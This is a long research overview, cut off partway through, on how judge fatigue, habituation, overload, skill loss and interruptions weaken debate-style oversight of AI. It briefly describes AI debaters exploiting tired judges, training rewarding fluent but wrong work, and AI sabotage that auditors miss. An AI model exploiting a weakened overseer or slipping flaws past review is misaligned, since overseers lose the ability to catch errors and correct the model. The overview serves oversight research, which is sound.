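# Human fatigue, interruptions and credibility limits in debate-style oversight of AI

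## What the human judge does in debate and amplification

Debate and amplification are methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. They belong to a group of methods called *scalable oversight*. AI systems do most of the analysis, and a person, the judge, decides a small part of it, such as which of two systems argued better or whether one line of a calculation follows from the line before. If well chosen, that small decision can settle a much larger question, so the judge needs to be right, and as reliable at the end of a long day of judging as at the start. Nobody appears to have measured how tiredness or interruption affects people who judge AI debates, so any claims about these effects rely on theorems, simulations and experiments with other kinds of human work.

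### Why ask someone who could not do the work

A beginner at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score to see who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate method, bases its case on this gap between producing something and checking it. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognise when other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are done well even if they cannot perform them. When an answer's flaws are too subtle for an unaided person to notice, the paper proposes having a second AI system point them out.

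A machine cannot take over the whole job, because correctness in many tasks depends on human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a contract. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and a human court ultimately decides what a passage means. Paying experts to read every draft that closely would cost far too much, so the method has to work with very little human attention per draft.

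The verdict can serve as a training reward or as a decision to accept an answer. In the 2018 proposal, the winning debater earns the reward, and over many debates the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. After training, the system can answer without a debate. In the 2023 version, debate continues after training but without people, and users trust the first system's output unless the second objects. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies the other use, in which a person must decide whether to accept one answer from a finished model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, combines the two uses in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. In that sketch, verdicts train the system, and a research paper the system later writes goes into use only if it survives all of a set number of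 debates.

A wrong verdict during training is only one misleading reward among very many, whereas a wrong verdict on whether to accept an output directly decides the outcome. UK AISI expects random mistakes to average out over training and worries only about systematic error, meaning errors that many judges make in the same direction. No experiment supports that expectation. It is reasonable for a judge whose mistakes fall evenly on both sides, but less so for a tired judge who starts accepting arguments without proper scrutiny.

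### Free-text debate

Suppose an AI system argues in 1,000 steps that a bridge design will carry its rated load. Step 618 is false because it uses the strength of the wrong grade of steel. The claim under review is that every step is correct, so this error makes it false. At two minutes a step, a judge would need more than 33 hours to read the whole argument.

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and the winner is rewarded at the loser's expense. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

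In the bridge example, the first system answers that the argument is sound, and the second answers that step 618 uses the wrong steel. The first may reply that the drawings specify that grade, and the second may respond that a later revision of the drawings changed it. The judge reads the question, the two answers and this exchange, but doesn't see the other 999 steps unless a debater quotes from them.

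The judge has to remember the whole debate, since a later statement may make no sense without an earlier one. The judge also has to hold off deciding. In the 2018 paper's example, two systems argue about a holiday destination. Bali looks better than Alaska until one system mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and that objection looks decisive until the other mentions the expedited passport service. The debate should end when the losing side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge feels certain.

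The rules also require judges to do something people may find unnatural. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, and the judge should then discount the other point too, even if it was more moving. Without this rule, the debaters would have to cover everything, so a short debate could not stand in for a long argument.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay from researchers at OpenAI, includes a trial debate between two human experts on quantum computing. The organisers capped the debate at 3,000 words and wanted judging to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. They offered the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

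### Recursive debate

*Recursive debate* follows a fixed structure that narrows the dispute to one subclaim. In the halving procedure that Irving and colleagues describe, the first system states its results after steps 500 and 1,000. The second system says which half contains the error, in this example the second half. The first system then states its result after step 750, the second picks steps 501 to 750, and so on. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 steps to one, so that both systems accept the result after step 617 and disagree only about step 618.

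The judge now reads a single step, along with its input and output. If the step makes sense by itself, the judge doesn't need to remember anything beyond the few minutes the check takes. The judge decides whether the step is correct, and the system that was right about it wins the whole debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might look in software work. One system submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. Their dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is running in production. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

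The theorem behind recursive debate comes from Irving and colleagues, who proved that a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in the class PSPACE by watching two debaters who play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. A judge who inspects answers directly can settle only questions in the class NP, where each correct answer has a short proof. They called these results analogies and left it to experiments to determine whether people can do the judge's job.

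Perfect play includes finding the false step. If neither system can tell where the error is, the second may pick the wrong half early and end up disputing step 200, which is correct. The judge checks step 200, correctly finds nothing wrong, and awards the debate to the system with the false argument. A more alert judge would not help, because the judge made no mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and the 2026 protocol is meant to reduce it by having the second system assign probabilities to subclaims when it cannot identify the false one. In a related arrangement, cross-examination, the first system writes out the whole computation and the second points directly to one alleged error, without any halving.

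### Consultancy

A chatbot user usually has no second system to point out a flawed step in an argument. *Consultancy* also uses only one AI system, which argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Zhang and colleagues write that Michael and others introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. They also note that, in experiments so far, judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

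The judge of the bridge argument reads the answer and the system's replies to questions. The judge chooses those questions, and nothing guarantees that any of them will come near step 618. The judge also relies more on memory here than in recursive debate. If the system's fourth reply gives one grade of steel and its fortieth gives another, only a judge who still remembers the fourth will notice. At the end, the judge decides whether to accept the answer.

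Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter form of the single-system review. The judge keeps a record, hidden from the system, of which checks have passed and how much evidence they add up to. Only passed checks count as evidence. Questions that merely ask for an explanation add none, but they still use up the *round budget*, the maximum number of checks the judge may make in one review. The review ends in rejection if any check fails or the rounds run out. The record holds much of what the judge would otherwise have to remember, and the rule for stopping no longer depends on how persuaded the judge feels.

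### Amplification

*Amplification* splits a hard question into smaller ones and combines their answers into an answer or a training signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced it and reported results in algorithmic environments. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic step as a person answering a question with access to a model. Training then teaches the model to imitate these joint answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

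To check whether all 1,000 steps of the bridge argument are correct, the person might split the question into ten, each about a hundred steps. Each of those splits into ten questions about ten steps, and each of those into ten questions about single steps. At any point in this tree, the judge reads one question and ten short answers, and needs to remember them only long enough to combine the answers into one. That answer passes up to a person or model that never sees the questions and answers below it.

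Each sitting is short, but a tree of this shape has 1,111 questions, 1,000 about single steps and 111 about combining answers. Irving and colleagues point out that human time is too valuable for this, so the method also trains models to do the splitting and combining in the person's place. Mistakes spread differently than in debate, because basic amplification has no opponent with a reason to object. If whoever answers the question about step 618 wrongly says that the step is fine, the judge one level up receives ten reassuring answers and reasonably reports that steps 611 to 620 are fine.

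The 2018 debate paper compares the two methods on the holiday question. If the judge can reliably compare two places, a debate needs only two statements, because the first system has to name the best place at once or its opponent will name a better one and win. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, which takes about ten levels of comparisons for 1,000 candidate places. The paper adds that debate's advantage disappears if amplification also trains the system that asks the subquestions as an adversary of the system that answers them.

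### False acceptance, false rejection and execution reliability

A *false acceptance* occurs when a review accepts a false claim, here the claim that all 1,000 steps are correct when step 618 is wrong. If step 618 were repaired, so that the whole argument was sound, a review that did not accept it would commit a *false rejection*. Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, a judge who runs out of rounds before gathering enough evidence also rejects the argument, even if every check passed.

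*Execution reliability* is the probability that the judge carries out a given check correctly. For step 618, the judge might look up the grade of steel in the latest drawings and compare it with the grade in the argument. The judge could misread the table or open last year's drawings. Zhang and colleagues ask for a lower limit on this probability that holds no matter what the system has just said or how smoothly it said it. Execution reliability is separate from the choice of check, so a judge can examine step 200 without error and still learn nothing about step 618.

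Some made-up figures show how the three terms connect. Suppose a recursive debate reaches step 618, the judge does the final check correctly 95 per cent of the time, and, in the worst case, a botched check always passes the step. The chance of false acceptance is then 5 per cent. If the judge's reliability has fallen to 80 per cent by late afternoon, the chance is 20 per cent, even with the same debaters and rules.

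### The assumption of a constant judge

Most of the theory assumes that the reliability of human answers does not vary with time or workload. To prove their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "true" or "false", always giving the same answer for the same statement. They acknowledged in their conclusion that the theory models judges as "limited but free of error".

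In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced the human judge with an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query in a single step. One version gives fixed answers, and another draws each answer independently at random to reflect the fuzziness of human opinion. Suppose a debate turns on whether a medical study has a serious flaw, and the first system predicts that three quarters of people would say it does. Human raters then answer the question, and the first system wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters. The random oracle can represent a judge who calls the study flawed three times in four, but not one whose rate falls from three quarters at nine o'clock to half at five, or whose answer depends on the previous twenty studies.

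The proof relies heavily on that independence. The verifier draws 192 × *d*² × log 100 answers to the one disputed question, where *d* is at least 150 times a number *K* that measures how strongly the final result responds to small changes in the oracle's answers. With *K* equal to 1 and natural logarithms, the minimum is about 20 million answers. These constants come from a proof, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses others, so the figure does not estimate how many people a real debate would need. It does show that the proof depends on a source that can answer a very large number of times without tiring. Spreading the question over many raters would reduce the load on each, but the raters would have to be interchangeable.

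Newer work keeps this assumption. The 2026 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues again ends by querying a fixed oracle for human judgement, which they call the ground truth. UK AISI lists "good human input" among the assumptions of its safety case and expects securing it to be one of the hardest parts.

There is a decent argument for the simplification. If a debate needs only one small check, the judge has hardly any time to tire during it, and theorists can study the debaters' incentives without modelling the judge's psychology. But the 2023 theorems limit the number of human answers per debate, and training involves many debates. The same judge may move from the bridge to a contract and then to a drug trial, carrying over any tiredness from the earlier debates.

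A second difficulty is that the theorems guarantee only agreement with the judge. As Zhang and colleagues observe, this line of formal work takes human judgements as defining what is correct. If a weary judge passes step 618, the step therefore counts as correct and the judge has made no error. The guarantee is useful only if the judge has looked up the right steel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues named fallible judgement as an open problem in 2023 and suggested modelling it as errors on either a limited set of questions or a random selection of them. Fatigue fits neither model well, because the same question can get a good answer early in the queue and a bad one late.

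Zhang and colleagues drop the idealisation by giving each round in their theorems its own lower limit on execution reliability, which may fall as the review goes on. They describe the round budget as reflecting limited attention and fatigue. But someone has to supply the reliability limits before the review starts, and the paper includes no measurements of them. Its simulations used language models in both roles, with no human judge.

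### Early doubts about judges, 2018 and 2019

The people who proposed debate were less sure of the judge than their theorem might suggest. In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, though researchers have since run such debates with language models. The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper was a simulation in which a small image classifier, not a person, judged pictures of handwritten digits. When the classifier could see six pixels of each picture, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

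Irving and colleagues used thought experiments to examine the role of human judges. In one, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, narrows to whether one sentence about "functors" follows from three others. A person who does not know the word can still check the logic, but the researchers wondered whether people are good at this and whether a debater could slip a hidden flaw past them. In another, a debate contains 100 statements and the judge can follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds under that restriction, but they suspected that real people would be weaker judges or more prone to error.

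Their other worry was *belief bias*, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. They suggested taking majority votes, giving more weight to better judges and training people to judge. They also cited psychological studies that had conflicting results on whether time pressure affects the bias. Participants in those studies solved reasoning problems and did not judge debates.

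*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* turned these doubts into a research programme. It lists human limits including bias, lack of expertise and a limited ability to think a problem through quickly. The authors' intuition, which they said was only that, was that debate might improve the judgement of people above a certain level of ability and worsen the judgement of people below it. If they were right, a gradual decline in a judge's ability over a day could have an abrupt effect, since a judge who starts slightly above the threshold may finish below it.

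The essay also recounts an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question at the outset, and the honest debater never found out what the misunderstanding was. In the next debate, on quantum computing, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly. Two informal debates on different questions cannot show that allowing questions caused the better result.

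"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" describes the hope of finding "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who outperform professionals. It sets out seven questions for social scientists, including how to select and train judges and whether the skill carries over from one subject to another. None of them is about how a judge's performance changes over a long session, yet the work could involve tens of millions of short interactions shared among tens of thousands of people. If ten thousand judges shared ten million judgements equally, each would make a thousand.

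## Fatigue, habituation and overload in long reviews

A judge may get worse over a thousand judgements for at least five reasons, and people tend to call all of them fatigue. Here, fatigue means only a decline in execution reliability caused by time or effort already spent. This includes fading attention during monotonous monitoring and tiredness from hard thinking. It excludes having a queue too long to read properly, carelessness after a long run of sound cases, and loss of skill after months without practice. The distinction matters because an hour's rest helps with fatigue but leaves an overloaded judge with a longer queue.

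| Condition | What it is | How to recognise it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Fewer detections of rare signals during an unbroken watch | Misses rise within the first half-hour and fall again after a pause | Short spells, breaks, feedback on results |
| Mental tiredness | A gradual, cumulative loss of capacity from demanding work | Hard cases go worse late in the day, whatever their subject | Shorter shifts, sleep, hard cases first |
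| Overload | More work waiting than the time allows | Time per case shrinks as the queue grows, even for a fresh judge | Fewer cases or more judges |
| Habituation | Less careful inspection after many cases that turned out to be fine | Quick approvals and missed planted errors, even from a rested judge | Planted errors with feedback, rotation |
| Skill loss | A decline in ability over months without practice | Weaker results on unaided tests taken when rested | Regular unaided practice, retraining |

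These signs and remedies are inferences from research on other kinds of human work. A judge can have several of the problems at once.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more signals as a patrol wore on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, a pointer moved in single steps, and participants had to report the occasional double step. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

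Mackworth also tested remedies. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes reports that shorter working periods also helped, as did amphetamines in the short term. In another early experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

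A fall in detections can mean that people have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or that they have become more reluctant to report what they see. *Signal detection theory* separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. It measures a person's sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a signal is the *criterion*. Suppose that in the morning a judge flags 800 of 1,000 faulty steps and, wrongly, 100 of 1,000 sound ones, which gives a *d′* of 2.12. If the afternoon figures are 700 and 55, *d′* has not changed. The judge recognises errors as well as before but needs more convincing to call a step wrong. If the figures are 700 and 100, *d′* has dropped to 1.81 and the judge has become worse at the task.

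Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become less sensitive to signals or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. Experiments by Broadbent and Gregory pointed to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found falling sensitivity. By 1977 the balance of evidence favoured the criterion, and where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by roughly 20 per cent. In 1995 a meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71, which is the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods divided by a measure of statistical error, so it doesn't translate into a percentage of missed signals.

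The meta-analysis has not ended the dispute. Klein and Feltmate point out that many vigilance experiments produce very few false alarms, which makes *d′* hard to estimate. People who look away or daydream also produce neither hits nor false alarms for a while, which looks in the data like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. A recent conference abstract by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, supports the criterion explanation.

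Under either account, the judge accepts more false steps. But a stricter criterion for reporting errors biases verdicts towards finding nothing wrong, and it may do so for every judge on a long shift. If so, the error is systematic, and adding judges or averaging over many training debates would not remove it. Clearer instructions or a higher penalty for missed errors might reduce the bias, but they would not restore lost sensitivity.

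Rare errors are also easier to miss, even without a long watch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when about one in a hundred did. The total number of misses still falls as targets become rarer. At those rates, people searching 10,000 pictures would miss 350 targets if half the pictures contained one, but only 30 if one in a hundred did. Each individual error is more likely to get through when errors are rare, which matters most when a single error can do great harm.

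Vigilance research offers a partial remedy. People who first practised with frequent signals did better in later sessions, whether signals were then common or rare. This supports training judges on material with many errors, although the experiments used simple signals. Even the "cognitive" tasks in the 1995 meta-analysis were things like spotting a zero among blurred digits, which is very different from judging whether an argument about steel is sound.

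### Hours of deciding

Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people reported a heavy mental workload on vigilance tasks such as watching a clock, although psychologists used to blame the decline in vigilance on boredom. This decline is therefore hard to separate from mental fatigue, which *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* defines as building up gradually with time on a "tedious but mentally demanding task". Reading arguments all day, as a judge does, is more demanding and perhaps less tedious, and the evidence on that kind of work is well known but weak.

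The best-known study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli parole judges made over ten months. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. About 65 per cent of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of a session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they fall back on the easy option of refusing.

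This reading assumes that the cases at the end of a session resembled those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole whenever the board hears them. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

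Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last slots with short, unfavourable ones. His simulations showed that this habit alone could produce part of the decline in favourable rulings. Tiredness may still cause some of the drop, but these records cannot show how much. Hearing cases in random order would settle this, which may be hard for a parole board to arrange but would be easy for software that assigns debates to judges.

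Large replications have found little trace of *ego depletion*, a theory that once seemed to explain the parole results. The theory is that self-control draws on a limited store, so an effortful task leaves a person with less of it for the next one. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between depleted and rested groups, with a confidence interval that included zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06. These experiments tired people for only minutes, so they provide little evidence about a judge in the seventh hour of a shift. They do undermine the idea that a few hard decisions use up willpower that the next decision needs.

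Sleep loss has clearer effects, but they vary by task. In pooled experiments on people kept awake, lapses in simple attention worsened by 0.78 standard deviations, while reasoning accuracy fell by only about 0.13, which is small enough to be chance. Staying awake all night differs from working through a long afternoon, but if the pattern carries over, a tired judge is more likely to misread a line than to misunderstand an argument.

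### Approving AI-written code

Reviewing AI-written code is closer to overseeing AI than watching a radar screen is. Reviewers usually work on a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program, which they can approve, comment on or ask to have changed. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied such reviews in public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, making 11,429 reviews over about seven months, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

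When each reviewer's later decisions were compared with their own earlier ones, approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About half of the reviewers (52 per cent) became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change. The paper also gives a larger rise, from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last, but this should be read with more caution. The researchers pooled everyone's reviews, ordered them by how many each reviewer had completed so far, and divided them into tenths. If they used raw counts, only people who reviewed a great deal could appear in the last tenth, and those people may have been more lenient from the start. The first comparison avoids this problem because it measures change within each person.

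While approvals rose, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the total length of the comments in a review fell from 18.6 words to 13.5. The typical delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This delay includes the time a request spent waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone looked at the code.

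Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have been struggling with a growing backlog, taking longer over each request but approving it in the end. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking so closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload. If justified trust were the only cause, they argue, reviewers would approve more often but inspect just as carefully. But reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved commented as much as before.

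The argument is somewhat persuasive but not conclusive, because comments record faults or questions, not the attention that went into finding them. If the code improved, even careful reviewers would approve more and comment less than they had before, with no loss of scrutiny. A reviewer may also sensibly spend less time on a source that has earned trust. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and all four of the agents they analysed separately were updated during the period.

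They did look for other causes. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, so later ones were probably not much easier to review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the first half of 2025, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general, though improving AI code would produce the same contrast. The most useful check separated a reviewer's experience from the date, since better agents should raise approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Experience predicted approval, while the date hardly did. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so there is little data to separate the two effects.

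An experiment could settle whether reviewers became less careful by planting the same faulty changes early and late in each reviewer's history and counting how many got through. Failing that, data on defects found after approval would help. Without either, the study is good evidence that people's behaviour changed as they reviewed more AI code, and moderate evidence that they became less careful.

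### Signs of a weakening reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also include missed planted errors among the warning signs they propose for organisations whose staff oversee AI agents. Other signs are that review time drops while approvals stay level, or doesn't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. A reviewer may also disagree with the agent less and less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes go up. A missed planted error can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. This is a position paper and does not test how well the signs work.

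Most of the signs don't show which of the five problems is present. Shorter reviews might come from a backlog or from habituation, and less disagreement might mean the agent has improved. A planted error has a known answer, so missing it is a failure whatever the cause, and when the misses occur can help narrow the cause down. Misses that cluster before each break suggest fatigue, misses that increase with the length of the queue suggest overload, and misses by a rested judge with few cases waiting suggest habituation or lost skill.

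The method needs many planted errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider a reviewer who catches half the errors and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of sound cases. They calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure this reviewer's *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. The reviewer's *d′* is 1.65, so a 20 per cent loss, about the size found in the older vigilance experiments, would lower it by 0.33. The difference between a morning test and an afternoon test of this size would have a standard error of about 0.35, which is larger than the loss. An organisation would have to pool results across many judges or many days to detect the loss.

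Mitchell and colleagues recognise that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data to rate staff, and staff could learn to produce good numbers, for instance by leaving a case open on screen for longer. Their remedies include compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and dividing long reviews among several people in shifts, although it is difficult to take over a review that someone else began. They also recommend removing productivity targets that reward quick approval.

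None of these remedies shortens a backlog. In an experiment on monitoring air traffic, 48 men spent two hours watching displays with four, eight or sixteen targets. Only those watching sixteen targets became steadily slower to respond. Workloads can also grow quickly in academic peer review. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose by 59.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by 31.9 per cent. The average load rose from 11.6 submissions per chair to 14.1. These counts do not measure the quality of the decisions.

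Giving each case more time may not solve overload. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured the same audits after 30, 60 and 90 minutes and found that accuracy improved only slightly, and that the gain was statistically uncertain.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's skill can decline over a year even if the reviewer is rested, attentive and has no backlog. Gan and Gan study this problem for people who normally work with an automated checker and must manage without it when it fails. The closest evidence they cite comes from colonoscopy. After several centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found a certain type of growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients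 may account for some of the drop.

Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. However, it is easy to recommend practice without keeping track of it. The American aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that it was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

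Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how a better checking tool can leave people catching fewer errors when it fails. An organisation pays for practice only while it prevents enough errors to justify the cost. The better the checker, the fewer errors human skill prevents while the checker works, so the organisation cuts back on practice. In their simulation, people with the best checker catch 99.3 per cent of errors while it runs and 21.5 per cent when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. All four figures depend on assumptions about costs and how fast skill fades, and none is a measured rate. Most of the gap closes within ten periods of retraining, though errors still get through in the meantime.

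Retraining has to start before anyone needs it. Suppose that people lose a tenth of their skill each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. They must start with 37 per cent more skill than the job requires (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37) to stay above that level until the training takes effect.

### Which of these problems a debate judge would share

None of this research involved people judging AI debates, so applying it to them requires considering how the work differs. Vigilance decline should carry over least, because the opposing debater can point out an alleged error to the judge, whereas a radar observer waits for a faint signal that may never come. The judge can also set the pace. In some experiments with complicated displays, where a signal could come from any of 6 to 36 sources, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though people missed many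 signals throughout. But when another researcher had people watch three displays at once, the decline began with the very first signal. A judge in a consultancy is more like the radar observer, because nobody else will point out errors.

Habituation probably does carry over to debate, in a different form. The opposing system has to object to something in every debate, even when nothing is wrong. If 95 of the last 100 objections were baseless, a judge may dismiss the next one without checking the grade of steel in the drawings. The luggage experiment suggests the same danger, though spotting an object in a picture is very different from weighing an objection. Unlike a parole board, debate organisers can mix in claims they know to be false, so that sound objections never become rare.

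Simple arithmetic is nearly enough to show that overload applies to debate too. A judge can hear 24 debates in an eight-hour day if each takes 20 minutes, the upper limit in the 2019 trial debate. A judge who has to clear 40 has only 12 minutes for each, however fresh or skilled.

The effect of mental tiredness depends largely on the type of debate. Free-text debate demands memory and patience, which a long day could plausibly wear down, though the parole study is poor evidence that it does. Recursive debate demands much less of both. But a judge whose tiredness mainly causes lapses of attention, as lack of sleep does, could easily get its one decisive check wrong, for example by opening last year's drawings. Skill loss would take months to appear. It would matter more to judges who have to follow a whole argument than to those who look up single facts, because someone who sees only the last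 disputed step gets no practice with the rest.

AI systems that learn from a judge's verdicts can adapt to the judge, unlike the double steps on Mackworth's clock in the laboratory. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve fluent, confident work, and training on those approvals produces more of it. An opponent in a debate has a reason to expose such tactics, but this doesn't help if the judge is too tired to check the opponent's claims. If tired judges tend to find nothing wrong, the system defending a false answer will win more often late in the day, and training will reinforce whatever it was doing when it won.

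## Interruptions and handovers between judges

Breaks and shorter shifts help a tired judge, but they also interrupt reviews. A judge who stops halfway through a debate and returns after lunch will remember the morning's arguments less clearly. If another judge takes over when a shift ends, the successor has only written notes on the earlier part. A protocol may also give each judge only a fragment from the start, so that nobody follows the whole debate. These judges have no earlier arguments to remember, but they can't see how their fragment fits the rest.

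Without experiments on interrupted debate judges, this section has to rely on studies of students doing laboratory tasks, nurses giving medication, and people judging claims about film reviews.

### What the judge has to keep track of

During a free-text debate, the judge needs to know which claims a debater has conceded, which are still in dispute, and which the judge has already checked. Suppose that, in the dispute over step 618, system A defends the step by quoting drawing 12, and system B replies that revision C of that drawing specifies a weaker steel. A concedes this but argues that the client never approved revision C. The judge opens the approval sheet, finds the client's signature, and then goes to lunch.

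After lunch, A closes by arguing that step 618 is correct because it uses the strength of the stronger grade, which drawing 12 specifies. A judge who remembers the morning rejects this, because A has conceded what revision C says and the client has signed that revision. A judge who has forgotten the concession sees a drawing and a matching number, and accepts a false claim. A judge who has forgotten only the signature thinks the approval is still an open question, and may give A the benefit of the doubt. A judge who has forgotten what the dispute was about may spend the afternoon on load calculations that nobody challenged.

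B can remind the judge of all this, which is an advantage of debate over consultancy. A transcript also helps, but only if the judge rereads it and notices the right line. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge's screen showed the whole transcript and, next to it, every quotation used so far, in story order. Judges still missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38 per cent of the debates they got wrong. Participants could take their turns at any time, so some judges probably came back to a debate after a long gap. The overall accuracy figures combine these debates with the ones that ran straight through, so they do not show whether gaps did any harm.

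### Interrupted work in the laboratory

An interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place in a task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small decisions about a letter and a digit on a screen, such as whether one of them was underlined or in italics. The word UNRAVEL gave the order of the decisions, but nothing on the screen showed which came next. About every six decisions, the students had to stop and type a few characters.

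After interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, students did the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent on later steps. After interruptions of 2.8 seconds, the figures were 4.3 and 2.0 per cent. The extra errors occurred only on the first step after the interruption. When students picked the right step, they were no more likely than usual to make the wrong decision on it. After the longer interruptions, they repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped the next one. Skipping a check is the more serious error for a judge because it may let a false claim through, while repeating one only takes extra time.

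The students took 3.04 seconds on the first step after a 4.4-second interruption, compared with 2.73 seconds on later steps, and shorter interruptions caused no measurable delay. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found the reverse: people were slow to resume but no less accurate. They suggest that richer displays in those studies may have let people work out where they had left off. If that is right, a judge with a good transcript should lose time after a break but make few extra errors.

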